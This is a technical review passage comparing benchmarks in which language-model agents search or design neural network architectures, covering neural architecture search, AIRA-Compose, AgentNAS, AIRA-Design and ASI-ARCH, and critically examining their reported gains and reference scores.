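# Benchmarks of AI agents that do machine learning research: designing new methods versus arranging given parts

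## What it means to compose and to design a neural network

Benchmarks for machine learning research agents are standardized tests in which a language model does machine learning research. The model changes a neural network, or the program that trains it, runs the experiment, reads the result and tries again. The benchmark scores the best result, often against one that people produced. Researchers published several of these tests in 2025 and 2026, partly because the results help researchers judge whether AI systems could come to do AI research on their own.

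The tests differ in how much they leave to the agent. In a composition task, the agent chooses or arranges parts that people have supplied. In a design task, the agent must specify a new part or method and write it as working code. Both kinds of task can lead to a claim that an AI has found a better architecture, but the claim means different things in each case. Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, built one framework of each kind, AIRA-Compose for arranging blocks and AIRA-Design for writing attention code.

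### Networks, training scripts and agents

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. A language model's network takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next word or word fragment; an image classifier takes in pixels and returns a label. The network computes its output in steps called layers. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) writes the simplest arrangement as a chain, A = Lₙ ∘ … ∘ L₁ ∘ L₀, in which each layer works on the output of the layer before it. Many networks add skip connections, which also send a layer's output directly to a layer further along the chain. The architecture specifies the kinds of layer, their order, their sizes and the connections between them, but not the values of the weights, which come from training.

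Language models are built from a few types of layer. An attention layer lets each position in the text take in information from other positions. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. A Mamba layer processes the sequence in order and carries a running summary forward. A primitive is a ready-made piece like these, used as the smallest unit of a search. A block is usually a short stack of layers, although White, Safari and colleagues (2023) note in *Neural Architecture Search* that usage varies from paper to paper.

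The training script is the program that finds the weights. It feeds data through the network, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this many thousands of times. It also sets values that are not part of the architecture, such as the size of each adjustment (the learning rate) and the length of training. Researchers then measure the validation loss, which is the error on data not used to adjust the weights. This loss depends on both the architecture and the script, so it is easy to attribute an improvement to one when the other caused it.

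An agent, in this setting, is a language model together with the program that lets it write and run code, see results and try again. The scaffold is the part of that program that determines how the agent searches. It may allow only one attempt, or have the model repeatedly improve its best attempt so far. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) requires that the system itself select the next action in at least one stage of research, so a person who prompts a chatbot step by step is not using a research agent.

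### Neural architecture search

Attempts to automate the choice of architecture go back to the late 1980s, and the field goes by the name of neural architecture search (NAS). Elsken, Metzen and Hutter divide it into three parts. The search space is the set of all architectures that a method can return. The search strategy picks which of them to try next, by chance, by mutating good candidates or by some other rule. Performance estimation gives each candidate a score, most simply by training it in full and testing it on held-out data. White and colleagues put the whole problem in one expression:

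$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

The right-hand side is ordinary training, which finds the weights *w* that give an architecture *a* the lowest error on the training data. The left-hand side compares architectures by their validation loss with those weights. The search can only return an architecture that was already in the set 𝒜, and in classical NAS a person defined 𝒜.

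Fully training every candidate takes too much compute, so most methods use a proxy, a smaller experiment that should predict the result of full training. These predictions can be wrong. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, reran a leading method called DARTS four times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and trained the winning network from each run further. The network that ranked first after 100 passes through the data ranked last after 600.

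NAS drew little attention until Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network to generate the architectures of others. This controller network output a sequence of tokens that described an architecture layer by layer. A program then built and trained the described network, and the network's accuracy was the reward used to improve the controller. The search used 800 GPUs for two weeks according to White and colleagues, or three to four weeks according to Elsken and colleagues.

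Much of the later saving in compute came from searching for one or two small cells, which researchers then stacked in a fixed outline, instead of searching for whole networks. Weight-sharing methods saved more by training a single large network that contained every candidate as a sub-network. The cell spaces still contained many architectures (White and colleagues give 10¹⁸ for the one that DARTS uses), but the fixed outline and fixed set of operations make it harder to find anything very unlike what people had already built.

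Methods were hard to compare because each group used its own search space and training script. Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019), in *NAS-Bench-101*, addressed this by defining a space of about 423,000 distinct image networks and training each one several times. They published the results as a table of over 5 million trained models, in which a researcher can look up a candidate's score in milliseconds. Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, published a smaller table. Their cell has four nodes, with an edge between every pair, which makes six edges. Each edge carries one of five operations, one of which deletes the edge. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 networks, and Dong and Yang trained all of them on three datasets. A search method that runs on such a table looks for the best network among those already listed.

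### How much the search space supplies

If people design a search space full of good networks, a method can seem effective merely by picking from it. Li and Talwalkar tested this with a procedure that uses no knowledge of what makes a network good. They drew architectures at random, trained each briefly, kept the top quarter for four times as much training, and repeated the cut. On Penn Treebank, a standard body of English text, this procedure tried more than 300 networks and reached a perplexity of 56.4 (perplexity measures prediction error for text, and lower is better). ENAS, a prominent method based on reinforcement learning, had a published figure of 56.3, which Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce. DARTS did somewhat better at 55.7. On CIFAR-10, the random procedure averaged 3.03% error against 2.76% for DARTS, and its best training run had 2.85% error, slightly below the published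 2.89% for ENAS.

The elaborate methods kept a lead over random search, but a smaller one than before, mainly because earlier comparisons on Penn Treebank had tried very few random architectures, one in one case and eight in another. A second variant, random search with shared weights, beat DARTS on the text task at 55.5, but a repeat with different random seeds scored 56.5, so the margins in this literature are about as large as the noise. A hand-designed network with an output layer outside the search space scored 54.4 and beat them all.

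The result follows from White and colleagues' observation that the best of *k* random draws lies, in expectation, in about the top 100/*k* percent of the space. Three hundred draws therefore reach roughly the top third of one percent. How good the best draw is depends on what the space contains.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, drew 214 random networks from the DARTS space and trained each in full on CIFAR-10. Accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. Replacing the set of operations with a deliberately poor one changed accuracy by only 0.18 of a percentage point, while changing the training script, with architectures drawn from the same space, changed it by more than three points. When they trained 32 of the networks twice with different seeds, the two rankings agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.48, where 1 means the same order). Most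 of the performance in that space came from its hand-designed outline and the training tricks, leaving little for any search to add.

This finding does not hold in every search space. White and colleagues cite work in which random search does badly on large and diverse spaces, where good networks are rare. Controls are therefore sensible, and *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends two: the average score of a randomly drawn network, and the best score from a random search under the same evaluation. A method should be credited for how much it improves on these scores. The same controls make sense when a language model does the searching.

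### Language models that write the architecture

A language model can write a network as program code, so it does not have to choose from a fixed menu of parts. Earlier researchers tried to avoid such a menu by building models from basic mathematical operations, but this required a great deal of computation. A language model has already learned from a large body of published work on architectures during training, so its first attempts are plausible networks.

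*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) combines the two approaches in a system called AgentNAS. A language model first proposes whole networks with their training settings, and other agents write the code and test it on short training runs, for up to 160 evaluations. The model then divides the best network into up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternative modules for each. An ordinary NAS algorithm searches the combinations. The language model's own network beat the best published baseline on 10 of 17 tasks, and the full system did so on 11.

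Part of this improvement came from composition. On Spherical, an image task, swapping modules between slots lowered the error from 47.4% to 45.2%, averaged over ten runs. Jeong and colleagues ran six tasks ten times each, and the gain from swapping was statistically significant on three of them.

The space again mattered more than the algorithm. With 160 evaluations in the slotted space, plain random search reached 11.28% error on the image task CIFARTile. With 1,000 evaluations in einspace, a far more general space that people had defined by a grammar, it reached 69.10%. The comparison somewhat favors the slotted space, because the language model had already used evaluations of its own to find a good starting network, and the training settings differed too. But it does show that the advantage came from the language model, which built the slotted space, whereas in the older work people built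 the space in which random search did well.

An agent that writes its own modules can also write defective ones, a failure that a finished menu mostly prevents. In AgentNAS, every module had to pass a check before the search began, with up to ten attempts at repair. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B still produced defective alternatives, and the NAS step made its results worse on five of six tasks. On one task, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 built search spaces around the network it had reached after 320 evaluations, but they failed the check in repeated trials, so Jeong and colleagues started the NAS step from its network after 160 evaluations instead.

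### Eighty-one networks and a new block

Suppose that a network has four layers and that each may be an attention layer, an MLP or a Mamba layer. There are 3⁴ = 81 such networks. If people have written the three blocks so that each accepts and returns data of the same shape, all 81 run, though some predict badly. For example, a network of four MLPs never passes information between positions, so it has to guess each word from only the one before it. Someone with enough computing power can train all 81 and needs no strategy for choosing which to try.

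Someone who can't test all 81 networks can test a random sample. The best of *k* different draws has an expected rank of 82/(*k* + 1), so the best of nine ranks about eighth on average. With sixteen layers, the number of possible networks rises to 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, and a good search strategy becomes worthwhile. The task is still of the same kind, because every answer is a list of choices that produces a network that runs.

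Now suppose the agent is asked for a new block that does the job of attention with less computation on long texts. There is no list of answers to choose from and no expected rank to calculate. The agent has to choose a computation and write the code for it, and most attempts can fail. The code may crash or return data of the wrong shape. The block may run but never learn, or learn but perform worse than attention. It may give each position access to the word that the network is meant to predict there, which produces a very low validation loss and a useless model. Even a block that avoids all these failures may turn out to be a known method under another name.

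A task whose answer is code is not necessarily a design task. An agent with a blank file can write a loop that puts attention at the odd positions and MLPs at the even ones, which is one of the 81. It can also write a block that runs attention and a Mamba layer side by side and adds their outputs. That network is outside the 81, and possibly nobody has trained it before, but both of its parts already existed. In AgentNAS, Jeong and colleagues tried three language models on Darcy Flow, a physics task about fluid moving through porous material. The models were free to write anything that ran, and all three wrote a version of the Fourier Neural Operator, a type of network published years earlier.

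### Three questions for any test

A benchmark's editable scope is the set of things the agent may change, which can be four choices in a list, one function in a frozen codebase, or everything. A wide scope gives the agent room to invent, but a better score can then come from more sources. AgentNAS, for example, lets the language model set the training recipe along with the network. Its final Darcy Flow network had an error of 0.006 under its own recipe, compared with 0.014 for einspace. When Jeong and colleagues retrained it under the much shorter einspace recipe, its error rose to 0.017, slightly worse than einspace's. On CIFARTile, AgentNAS stayed far ahead under the same control, with 18.0% error against 37.2% for einspace, so the architecture did account for the lead on that task.

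If an agent can earn full marks on a task by competently arranging published parts, a high score is evidence that it can do that, but not that it could also have invented something. This is true even when the task allows invention. Darcy Flow allowed it, but a known type of network was enough.

A validation loss does not show whether a method is original or copied. Ding and colleagues observe that NAS always had a success criterion that a machine could check, which is a real strength, but the criterion measures performance. To establish that a method is new, someone has to compare it with earlier work, and this is not yet routine. Ding and colleagues coded the papers of 24 research systems and found that 38% reported a way of verifying novelty. They treat this figure as a rough indication because their two coders agreed less often about novelty than about whether a system's code had been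 released.

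## Arranging given blocks: AIRA-Compose

AIRA-Compose is an almost pure composition task. Pepe and colleagues at Meta's research laboratory FAIR ask the agent for a string of 16 symbols, each standing for one layer of a language model. The smaller version has two symbols, for attention and an MLP, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible networks. The larger version adds Mamba, which raises the number to about 43 million. The agent does not choose what happens inside a layer, how wide the layer is or how the network trains.

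Pepe and colleagues make claims much larger than the task. They present AIRA-Compose and its companion AIRA-Design as "a clear step toward recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that improve their own successors. They report that the networks from AIRA-Compose beat both Meta's language model Llama 3.2 and networks from an older search method that used no language model. How much credit the agents deserve depends on what people had already built into the procedure.

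### The agent's loop

Eleven agents took part, and each had 24 hours. They ran in AIRA-dojo, a program that gives the language model a few operations. *Draft* produces a first answer, *debug* repairs an answer that failed, and *improve* changes a working answer to try to raise its score. *Analyze* has the model study the results so far before it tries again. The scaffold picks the next operation and the answer it starts from. A greedy scaffold picks the best answer so far. Pepe and colleagues wrote the task in the format of AIRS-Bench, a suite of machine learning research tasks for agents.

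The candidate networks have only millions of parameters and train on one of three proxies. MAD is a set of six artificial exercises, such as recalling an item from earlier in a sequence or copying only the marked symbols. BabiStories is a set of machine-written stories that use a child's vocabulary. The third is a small sample of DCLM, a very large collection of web text on which the final models also train.

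### What the procedure takes from Composer

The steps after the search come from *Composer* (Acun, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), an earlier framework that shares three authors with AIRA-Compose. *Composer* searched for the same kind of string with Bayesian optimization. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict each untested string's accuracy, with a margin of uncertainty. It then tests strings whose predictions are high or very uncertain, and refits the model.

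Acun and colleagues compared three ways of organizing the search. One searched all 6 or 16 layers of a small network at once. The other two built the network up a few layers at a time, adding new layers either at the end or in the middle and freezing the rest. All three produced networks that beat Llama 3.2 at one billion parameters (1B). Searching all layers at once produced networks with attention in only a third of their layers, compared with half in Llama, which alternates attention and MLP layers. These networks had a validation loss 0.01 to 0.02 lower than those from the search that added layers at the end, and finding them took less compute. Networks with less attention also need less memory to run, because each attention layer stores data about every earlier position in the text. Acun and colleagues report that this stored data shrank by a factor of 1.69 on average.

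Acun and colleagues also found that the obvious proxy worked badly. They shrank the model and the web text together, in the proportions that scaling research recommends, and searched over four-layer networks with 4 million parameters. The resulting 1B network was only slightly better than Llama 3.2, and its lead shrank with more training. Keeping the candidate networks large and shrinking only the data worked well but took more than 25 GPU-days. Searching on MAD used less than an eighth as much compute and still produced networks that beat Llama. They suspect that small networks can learn MAD's exercises because the vocabulary is small, and that the exercises resemble what large models have to do, but they say the quality of proxies needs further study. It would be hard to predict from first principles that copying symbols is a better proxy for performance on web text than a sample of that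 text, and people found this out by training 1B models.

A search usually ends with several good strings, and the next step, aggregation, merges them into one. Composer groups the tested strings by accuracy, takes the top group 𝒞 and holds a vote at each layer *i*:

$$\hat{a}_i = \operatorname{mode}\,\{\, a_i^{(m)} : \mathbf{a}^{(m)} \in \mathcal{C} \,\}$$

Here *a*ᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾ is the primitive that string *m* has at layer *i*, and the mode is the most frequent one. The vote can produce a string that nobody tested. Suppose the top group were AMM, MAM and MMA, where A is attention and M an MLP. M has two votes out of three at every layer, so the vote returns MMM, a network without any attention. Real groups are larger and their members more alike, so a result this extreme is unlikely. Acun and colleagues also tried votes that take the preceding layers into account, as well as just keeping the best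 string. The plain vote gave the best large models, which they attribute to the vote smoothing out noise from the small experiments.

The last step enlarges the network. Stretching lengthens each run of identical layers by a factor *s*, the ratio of the target size to the size searched, and rounds up:

$$(p_g,\; h_g) \;\rightarrow\; (p_g,\; \lceil s \cdot h_g \rceil)$$

Here *p*_g is the primitive in run *g* and *h*_g is the number of layers in that run. Stretching AMM with *s* = 2 gives AAMMMM, while stacking repeats the whole string to give AMMAMM. Stretching is meant to preserve the ratio between the primitives, but rounding changes it slightly. With *s* = 3.5, for example, one attention layer followed by two MLPs becomes four followed by seven. Composer then restores the layers to Llama 3.2's width. Pepe and colleagues enlarge their agents' networks in the same two ways, to 350 million,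 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

### The parts that people designed

People therefore chose the primitives, the string length and the proxies, wrote the code that trains the candidates, and devised the vote and the two ways of enlarging a network. The agents chose which strings to try. That is a real part of the work and is not trivial in the larger space, but Composer shows that an ordinary optimizer can do it too.

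The primitives already contain a good deal of knowledge. None of them leaks information from later positions in the text to earlier ones, so no chain of them does either. *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work it takes to prevent such leaks without ready-made primitives. Its search space, einspaceAR, consists of networks built from operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Attention is one of a great many possible arrangements of these operations, and most ways of multiplying two sequences together leak information from later positions.

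They considered several simple repairs and rejected each. One was to block future positions at every softmax, where standard attention normally blocks them. But a random search may put a different operation after the multiplication, and that operation would mix in future information. Replacing the multiplication with a ready-made attention layer would solve that case, but the search would no longer work from basic operations. Instead, they had every operation in a candidate network record which values contain future information, so that later operations can remove those values correctly. As a further test, they cut off each text at a given position and checked that the prediction there stayed the same.

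Under these rules, an evolutionary search that started from random networks found workable sequence models on MAD and BabiStories, with up to about 20 million parameters. Woehrle and colleagues want to show that a search can reach such models without being given their main parts, and they do not claim a record. They place Composer among the methods that still search over predefined modules. They also think it likely that automated search did not discover attention before people did because its search spaces were too narrow. An agent in AIRA-Compose could not make a comparable discovery, whichever string it chose.

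### Results at one billion parameters

The agents tested 2,307 unique architectures in the two-primitive space, which is 3.52% of the 65,536 possible. Pepe and colleagues give the share as 3.17%, which would be about 2,077 architectures, but the discrepancy is minor. Pepe and colleagues took 14 architectures forward from the two spaces combined. They call those with only attention and MLPs AIRAformers, and those that also contain Mamba AIRAhybrids.

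The best evidence for the method is the comparison with Llama 3.2. At 1B parameters, AIRAformer-D reached a validation loss of 2.734, against 2.815 for Llama, which corresponds to a perplexity about 8% lower. On downstream tests of skills such as question answering, AIRAformer-D gained 2.4 percentage points over Llama in average normalized accuracy and AIRAhybrid-D gained 3.8 (written as 2.4% and 3.8% in the abstract). Normalized accuracy is adjusted so that tests with different rates of lucky guessing can be averaged.

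Acun and colleagues had already shown that the arrangement of layers in Llama 3.2 could be improved, so a better test of the agents is to compare their results with what Composer found in the same kind of space. AIRAhybrid-D had a loss of 2.719, only 0.005 lower than the best hybrid found with Composer, at 2.724. AIRAhybrid-D beat Llama by 0.096, and Composer's hybrid had already achieved 0.091 of that gain. On the Core score, an average over the standard tests that accompany DCLM, Composer's hybrid did better, scoring 49.3 to AIRAhybrid-D's 48.5.

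Pepe and colleagues trained each hybrid from a single random seed. A difference of 0.005 in loss could easily come from the seed. In Acun and colleagues' experiments, just organizing the search differently changed the loss by two to four times as much. The 0.8-point deficit on the Core score could be noise too. The results are best read as a tie, which does not fit the abstract's statement that the new networks "consistently outperform" those found with Composer.

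Even the comparison with Llama deserves some caution, because such margins depend on the experiment. The first version of *Composer* (Acun, Sinha and colleagues, October 2025) reported that its networks lowered the loss by 0.05 to 0.08 relative to Llama 3.2. The conference version, which extends the range of sizes to 8 billion parameters, reports a reduction of 0.03. The networks still had a lower loss than Llama 3.2, but the reported gain was about 40 to 60 percent smaller.

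### What it means to scale faster

The abstract also includes claims about two other networks. AIRAformer-C "scales 54% and 71% faster" than Llama 3.2 and Composer's best Transformer, respectively. AIRAhybrid-C scales 23% faster than Nemotron-2, a hybrid model from Nvidia, and 37% faster than Composer's best hybrid. These figures do not mean that the networks train faster or are better for their size.

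As a model gets more computing power for its training, its loss tends to fall along a curve that researchers often write as

$$L(C) = A \cdot C^{-\alpha}$$

where *C* is the amount of compute, *A* sets the height of the curve and α its slope. On logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line. To scale 37% faster is to have a slope 1.37 times as steep, so that each doubling of compute removes a larger fraction of the loss. The height is a separate matter. Among the hybrids, AIRAhybrid-C had the steepest slope and also the highest loss at the sizes that Pepe and colleagues trained. Anyone choosing a model of one of those sizes would choose a different one.

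If both lines stayed straight, the steeper one would eventually cross below the other. Where this happens depends heavily on the slopes. In an invented example, one network has a loss of 2.80 and a slope of 0.050, and a second has a loss of 2.90 and a slope 37% steeper. The second catches up at about 7 times the compute. If its slope were only 10% steeper, it would need about 1,100 times the compute. A steep slope can also come from an unusually poor result at the smallest size. The slope of AIRAhybrid-C is a reason to train a larger version, but until someone does, any advantage at larger sizes is only a forecast.

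The D networks had the best accuracy results, while the C networks scaled best. With 14 candidates compared on several measures, at least one was likely to do well on each measure partly by luck. Training the chosen network again would show how much of its lead remains.

### A string as a test of an agent

Pepe and colleagues chose weaker language models for AIRA-Compose because the output is only a string. This was a sensible way to save money, but the choice also shows that they did not expect the task to need a strong model. A good result is therefore poor evidence of what the strongest models can do. If stronger models scored about the same, the task also could not measure progress from one generation to the next. This last point is conjecture, since a stronger model might still find good strings in fewer attempts.

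Searching the smaller space seems to take little skill. The best of 2,307 different strings drawn at random would rank about 28th out of 65,536 by proxy score, on average. The larger space has many more strings, but the same number of random draws would again reach the top 0.05%. Composer also found that about a third of the layers should be attention, and only 4,368 of the 65,536 strings have exactly five attention layers out of 16. A language model that had learned this rule of thumb from published work could try more than half of those strings in 2,307 attempts.

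A convincing test of the agents would therefore also include random search (the usual NAS control) and Bayesian optimization, all using the same number of evaluations, proxy, vote and method of enlargement. Comparing finished 1B models is more useful to someone who wants a good model, but it can't separate the effect of the chosen strings from the effects of later steps.

The networks still have value, because an AIRAformer with a lower loss than Llama at the same size is a better model regardless of who or what found it.

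### AgentNAS, where the language model writes the menu

AgentNAS reverses these roles. Jeong and colleagues separated the language model's work from the search to measure what each contributes, so their experiments usefully complement AIRA-Compose.

In the first phase, a planning agent can send another agent to inspect the data, propose up to eight networks at a time, or stop. Each network trains for 30% of the intended time, up to one GPU-hour. The planner then receives an updated ranking, records what worked and proposes the next batch. At the end, the system trains the eight best candidates in full and keeps the one with the best validation result. The later phases start from that network.

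The second phase divides the seed into slots, most of which hold a whole stage of the network. Smaller slots between them are empty by default and can take an extra operation, such as a normalization step. Another slot multiplies the learning rate by a factor between 0.25 and 4, because a learning rate that suits the seed may not suit a modified network. When Jeong and colleagues tried giving every operation its own slot, there were about 10⁹⁰ combinations. The limit of twenty slots with eight alternatives each reduces this to 8²⁰, or roughly 10¹⁸, about the size of the DARTS space.

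The third phase searches those combinations by evolution. It keeps a population of 16 networks, changes a good one slightly, tests the result and discards the oldest. Like the first phase, it has a budget of 160 evaluations.

To find out what each step contributes, Jeong and colleagues replaced the language model's seed with a standard published image network and ran the second and third phases with it. The table gives the test error in percent for five of their six tasks. It omits the sixth, Darcy Flow, because the published network needed more memory than their GPUs had.

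| Task | Published network, no search | Published network after slotted search | Language model's seed | Seed after slotted search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 71.65 | 53.51 | 45.08 | 38.71 |
| CIFARTile | 52.87 | 21.99 | 11.20 | 8.48 |
| Chesseract | 40.65 | 40.19 | 33.84 | 31.39 |
| Language | 7.40 | 3.35 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| NinaPro | 7.13 | 6.68 | 8.35 | 8.04 |

The second and third columns of figures each used 160 evaluations, so they compare two methods on the same budget. On four of the five tasks, having the language model design a whole network worked better than having it write alternatives for parts of an old one. The reverse was true on NinaPro, where the task is to recognize hand gestures from muscle signals. The final column used another 160 evaluations and shows a much smaller improvement. On CIFARTile, the language model's seed had an error 42 percentage points below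 that of the published network, and searching the slots lowered it by another 3 points.

These figures come from single runs, and the Spherical one overstates the benefit of the search, which averaged a gain of only 2.2 points on that task over ten runs. The search also produced significant gains on CIFARTile and Chesseract. On the other three tasks, the average error was slightly higher after the search than before it. Within the slots, evolution and random search each did better on three tasks.

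The training settings usually explain only a small part of the first phase's success. Jeong and colleagues fixed the architecture of the first network the language model proposed and let the model tune only the training settings for 160 evaluations. On CIFARTile, this reduced the error from 69.6% to 57.2%, while changing the architecture as well reduced it to 11.2%. The same pattern held on five of the six tasks.

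On Language, the exception, the first proposal had a test error of 0.32%. The architecture search lowered the validation error in short training runs, its proxy for final performance, from 9.98% to 5.98%, but the network it selected had a higher test error of 0.85%. AIRA-Compose runs a similar risk with a much larger difference in scale, since its candidates have millions of parameters and its final models have billions.

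Seven of the 17 tasks also tested whether the language model was relying on its memory of known datasets. It received a placeholder name and the shapes of the data, but no description of the subject. It could inspect the data, but identified the subject of only one task, Chesseract, which involves predicting the result of a chess game from the board position. AgentNAS still averaged an error of 13.1% on the seven, against 15.0% for the best of six conventional methods on each task. So the model didn't need to recognize a dataset to design a good network for it, although it could still draw on what it had learned about networks in general.

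Model strength affected the phases differently. Qwen3.6 had trouble with the slots, but it produced better seeds than GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 on two of the six tasks. Writing one good network seems easier than writing several dozen modules that fit together in any combination. AIRA-Compose requires neither, because people wrote its modules and made sure they fit.

The slots also limit what the search can find. For Darcy Flow, every alternative that Sonnet wrote for the central layers kept the same core operation, so the algorithm could not change that operation and brought no improvement. Claude Opus 4.6's alternatives included a lighter version of the operation. The algorithm selected it, and Opus's seed was the only one of three that improved.

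## Writing new attention code: AIRA-Design and ASI-ARCH

In AIRA-Design, the agent writes the code inside an attention layer, which AIRA-Compose treated as a single symbol in a string. The code is for sequences so long that ordinary attention takes a great deal of computation. The two frameworks come from the same laboratory and run their agents in the same AIRA-dojo loop, so they are the closest available comparison between a composition task and a design task. The comparison is still loose, because Pepe and colleagues used 20 agents for AIRA-Design and 11 for AIRA-Compose, and the scores measure different things.

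### Why long sequences are expensive

An attention layer compares every position in a sequence with every other position. From each position it computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. With these collected in the matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, the layer returns

$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where *d* is the length of a query. For a sequence of *n* positions, *QK*ᵀ is a table with *n* rows and *n* columns, and each entry measures how relevant one position is to another. The softmax turns each row into weights that add up to one, and the layer uses these weights to average the values. A sequence of 1,000 positions needs a million entries and one of 4,000 needs 16 million, so four times the length costs 16 times as much.

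Many methods avoid computing the full table. The simplest is to cut the sequence into chunks and compare positions only within each chunk. With chunks of length *c*, the number of comparisons falls from *n*² to *nc*. For *n* = 4,096 and *c* = 128, that is about 524,000 instead of 16.8 million. However, no information passes between chunks. *Mega* (2022) reduces this problem by running a moving average along the sequence before the attention step, so that each position includes some information from nearby positions. On texts of about 4,000 characters, the chunked version of Mega ran 5.5 times as fast as a standard Transformer (a network of attention and MLP layers) and used 13% of the memory.

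Another approach drops attention altogether. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021) introduced S4, a layer that carries a running state along the sequence, much as the later Mamba layer does. The computation S4 needs grows far more slowly with sequence length than attention's does, and at the time S4 had the best published result on every task in the benchmark that AIRA-Design now uses.

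### What the agents had to write

That benchmark is Long Range Arena, a set of classification tasks on long sequences. Pepe and colleagues used three of them. In ListOps, the network reads a nested expression and outputs its value, a single digit. The operators include the maximum and the median (*Converting Transformers into DGNNs Form*, 2025). For example, [MAX 3 [MEDIAN 1 8 5] 2] has the value 5, but the real expressions are far longer. In Text, the network reads a film review one character at a time and classifies it as positive or negative. In Retrieval, it reads two scientific papers and predicts whether they are related.

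The agent must write a file called model.py with a component named CustomEncoder, which processes the sequence without computing the full attention matrix. Each task has one version in which the agent also controls hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, and one in which it doesn't. A good score in the second version is much easier to attribute to the encoder.

On Long Range Arena, better training can raise a score by 10 or 20 points with little or no change to the basic mechanism. S4 improved from 76.0% to 86.8% on the Text task between its first and second versions, and *Mega* notes that the second version used larger networks and better-tuned hyperparameters. The standard Transformer had a published score of 57.5% on the Retrieval task, but *Mega* reports 79.1% from its own retraining of the model.

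The 20 agents made 1,680 runs, an average of 84 each. Some runs of a design task produce nothing usable, so Pepe and colleagues also track the valid submission rate, the share of runs that end in an answer the scoring program can grade. An average over valid runs alone can mislead. For example, one agent might score 80% in each of ten runs, while another scores 85% in four runs and fails in six. Leaving out the failures gives the second agent the higher average. It may be the better choice for someone who can make ten attempts and keep only the best, but not for someone who needs a working encoder from a single attempt.

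### Which human scores the agents came close to

Pepe and colleagues report that the best encoders came within 2.3 points of the human state of the art on Retrieval and 2.6 points on Text. Their abstract gives no such figure for ListOps, presumably because the gap was larger there. The gaps depend on which human scores are used. Pepe and colleagues used 81.76% for Retrieval, 90.53% for Text and 63.79% for ListOps.

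The figures for Text and ListOps match, to two decimal places, the best results in *Megalodon* (2024), which describes a successor to Mega. But Megalodon's best score on Retrieval is 91.76%, exactly ten points higher than the figure in AIRA-Design. The most likely explanation is a one-digit typo. Even if Pepe and colleagues used another source, 81.76% was not the human state of the art in 2026, because the first version of S4 had already reached 87.09%.

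The table gives accuracy in percent. The agents' scores are the human reference minus the reported gap, so they are approximate.

| Network | ListOps | Text | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, first published scores | 36.37 | 64.27 | 57.46 |
| Transformer, trained again for *Mega* | 37.11 | 65.21 | 79.14 |
| S4, first version | 58.35 | 76.02 | 87.09 |
| S4, second version | 59.60 | 86.82 | 90.90 |
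| Mega with chunks | 58.76 | 90.19 | 90.97 |
| Mega | 63.14 | 90.43 | 91.25 |
| Megalodon with chunks | 62.23 | 90.53 | 91.74 |
| Megalodon | 63.79 | 90.48 | 91.76 |
| Reference in AIRA-Design | 63.79 | 90.53 | 81.76 |
| Best agent-written encoder | – | about 87.9 | about 79.5 |

The best encoder did well on Text, scoring about 87.9%, ahead of both versions of S4 and more than 20 points ahead of the standard Transformer. On Retrieval, the gap to Megalodon is about 12.3 points instead of 2.3, and the best encoder did about as well as the retrained Transformer. Matching full attention without building the full table is useful because the encoder should take less compute to run, but its Retrieval score is far below the state of the art.

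The choice of reference also affects any normalized score. AIRS-Bench normalizes scores against the human state of the art so that tasks with different metrics share one scale. On a simple linear scale, for example, 0 could stand for guessing, which gets half of the Retrieval questions right, and 1 for the human reference. An accuracy of 79.5% then scores (79.5 − 50)/(81.76 − 50), or 0.93, against a reference of 81.76%, but only 0.71 against 91.76%. The gap looks even larger in error rates, since the agents' encoder gets about 20.5% of the pairs wrong and Megalodon 8.2%.

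### Whether the task required a new mechanism

Pepe and colleagues describe the assignment as writing "novel attention mechanisms", but accuracy on Long Range Arena can't show whether an agent's mechanism is novel. An agent that remembered the chunked version of Mega and coded it correctly would score about 90% on Text and 91% on Retrieval, better than the best agents did on either task. The benchmark is also old and much studied. Smith, Warrington and Linderman (2022) reported an average of 87.4% across all its tasks in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling*. Language models have very probably seen descriptions of these methods, and perhaps their code, during training.

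The Text task in particular needs less long-distance comparison than the benchmark's name suggests. When *Mega* reduced the chunks to 16 characters, accuracy on Text stayed at around 90%, but removing the moving average made accuracy fall sharply. An encoder with very short attention windows and a good moving average can therefore do well, and both are standard parts.

AIRA-Design is still harder than AIRA-Compose, even for an agent that only reimplements a known method. The agent has to remember how the method works, code it without errors, and get it to train. The best scores are evidence of that engineering skill, and the evidence is stronger for Text than for Retrieval.

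### ASI-ARCH and linear attention

In a larger project with more emphasis on invention, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had agents redesign a type of attention for language models. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* reports 105 new "state-of-the-art" architectures. They released their system, ASI-ARCH, in July 2025 and have since added experiments with newer language models to the paper. They describe ASI-ARCH as a move from automated optimization to automated innovation, because the agents write code freely instead of choosing from a fixed search space.

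The object of the search is linear attention, whose cost grows in proportion to the length of the text. A basic version keeps a matrix *S* as its memory. At position *t*, it adds the new value *v* under the key *k*, and then reads the memory with the query *q*:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

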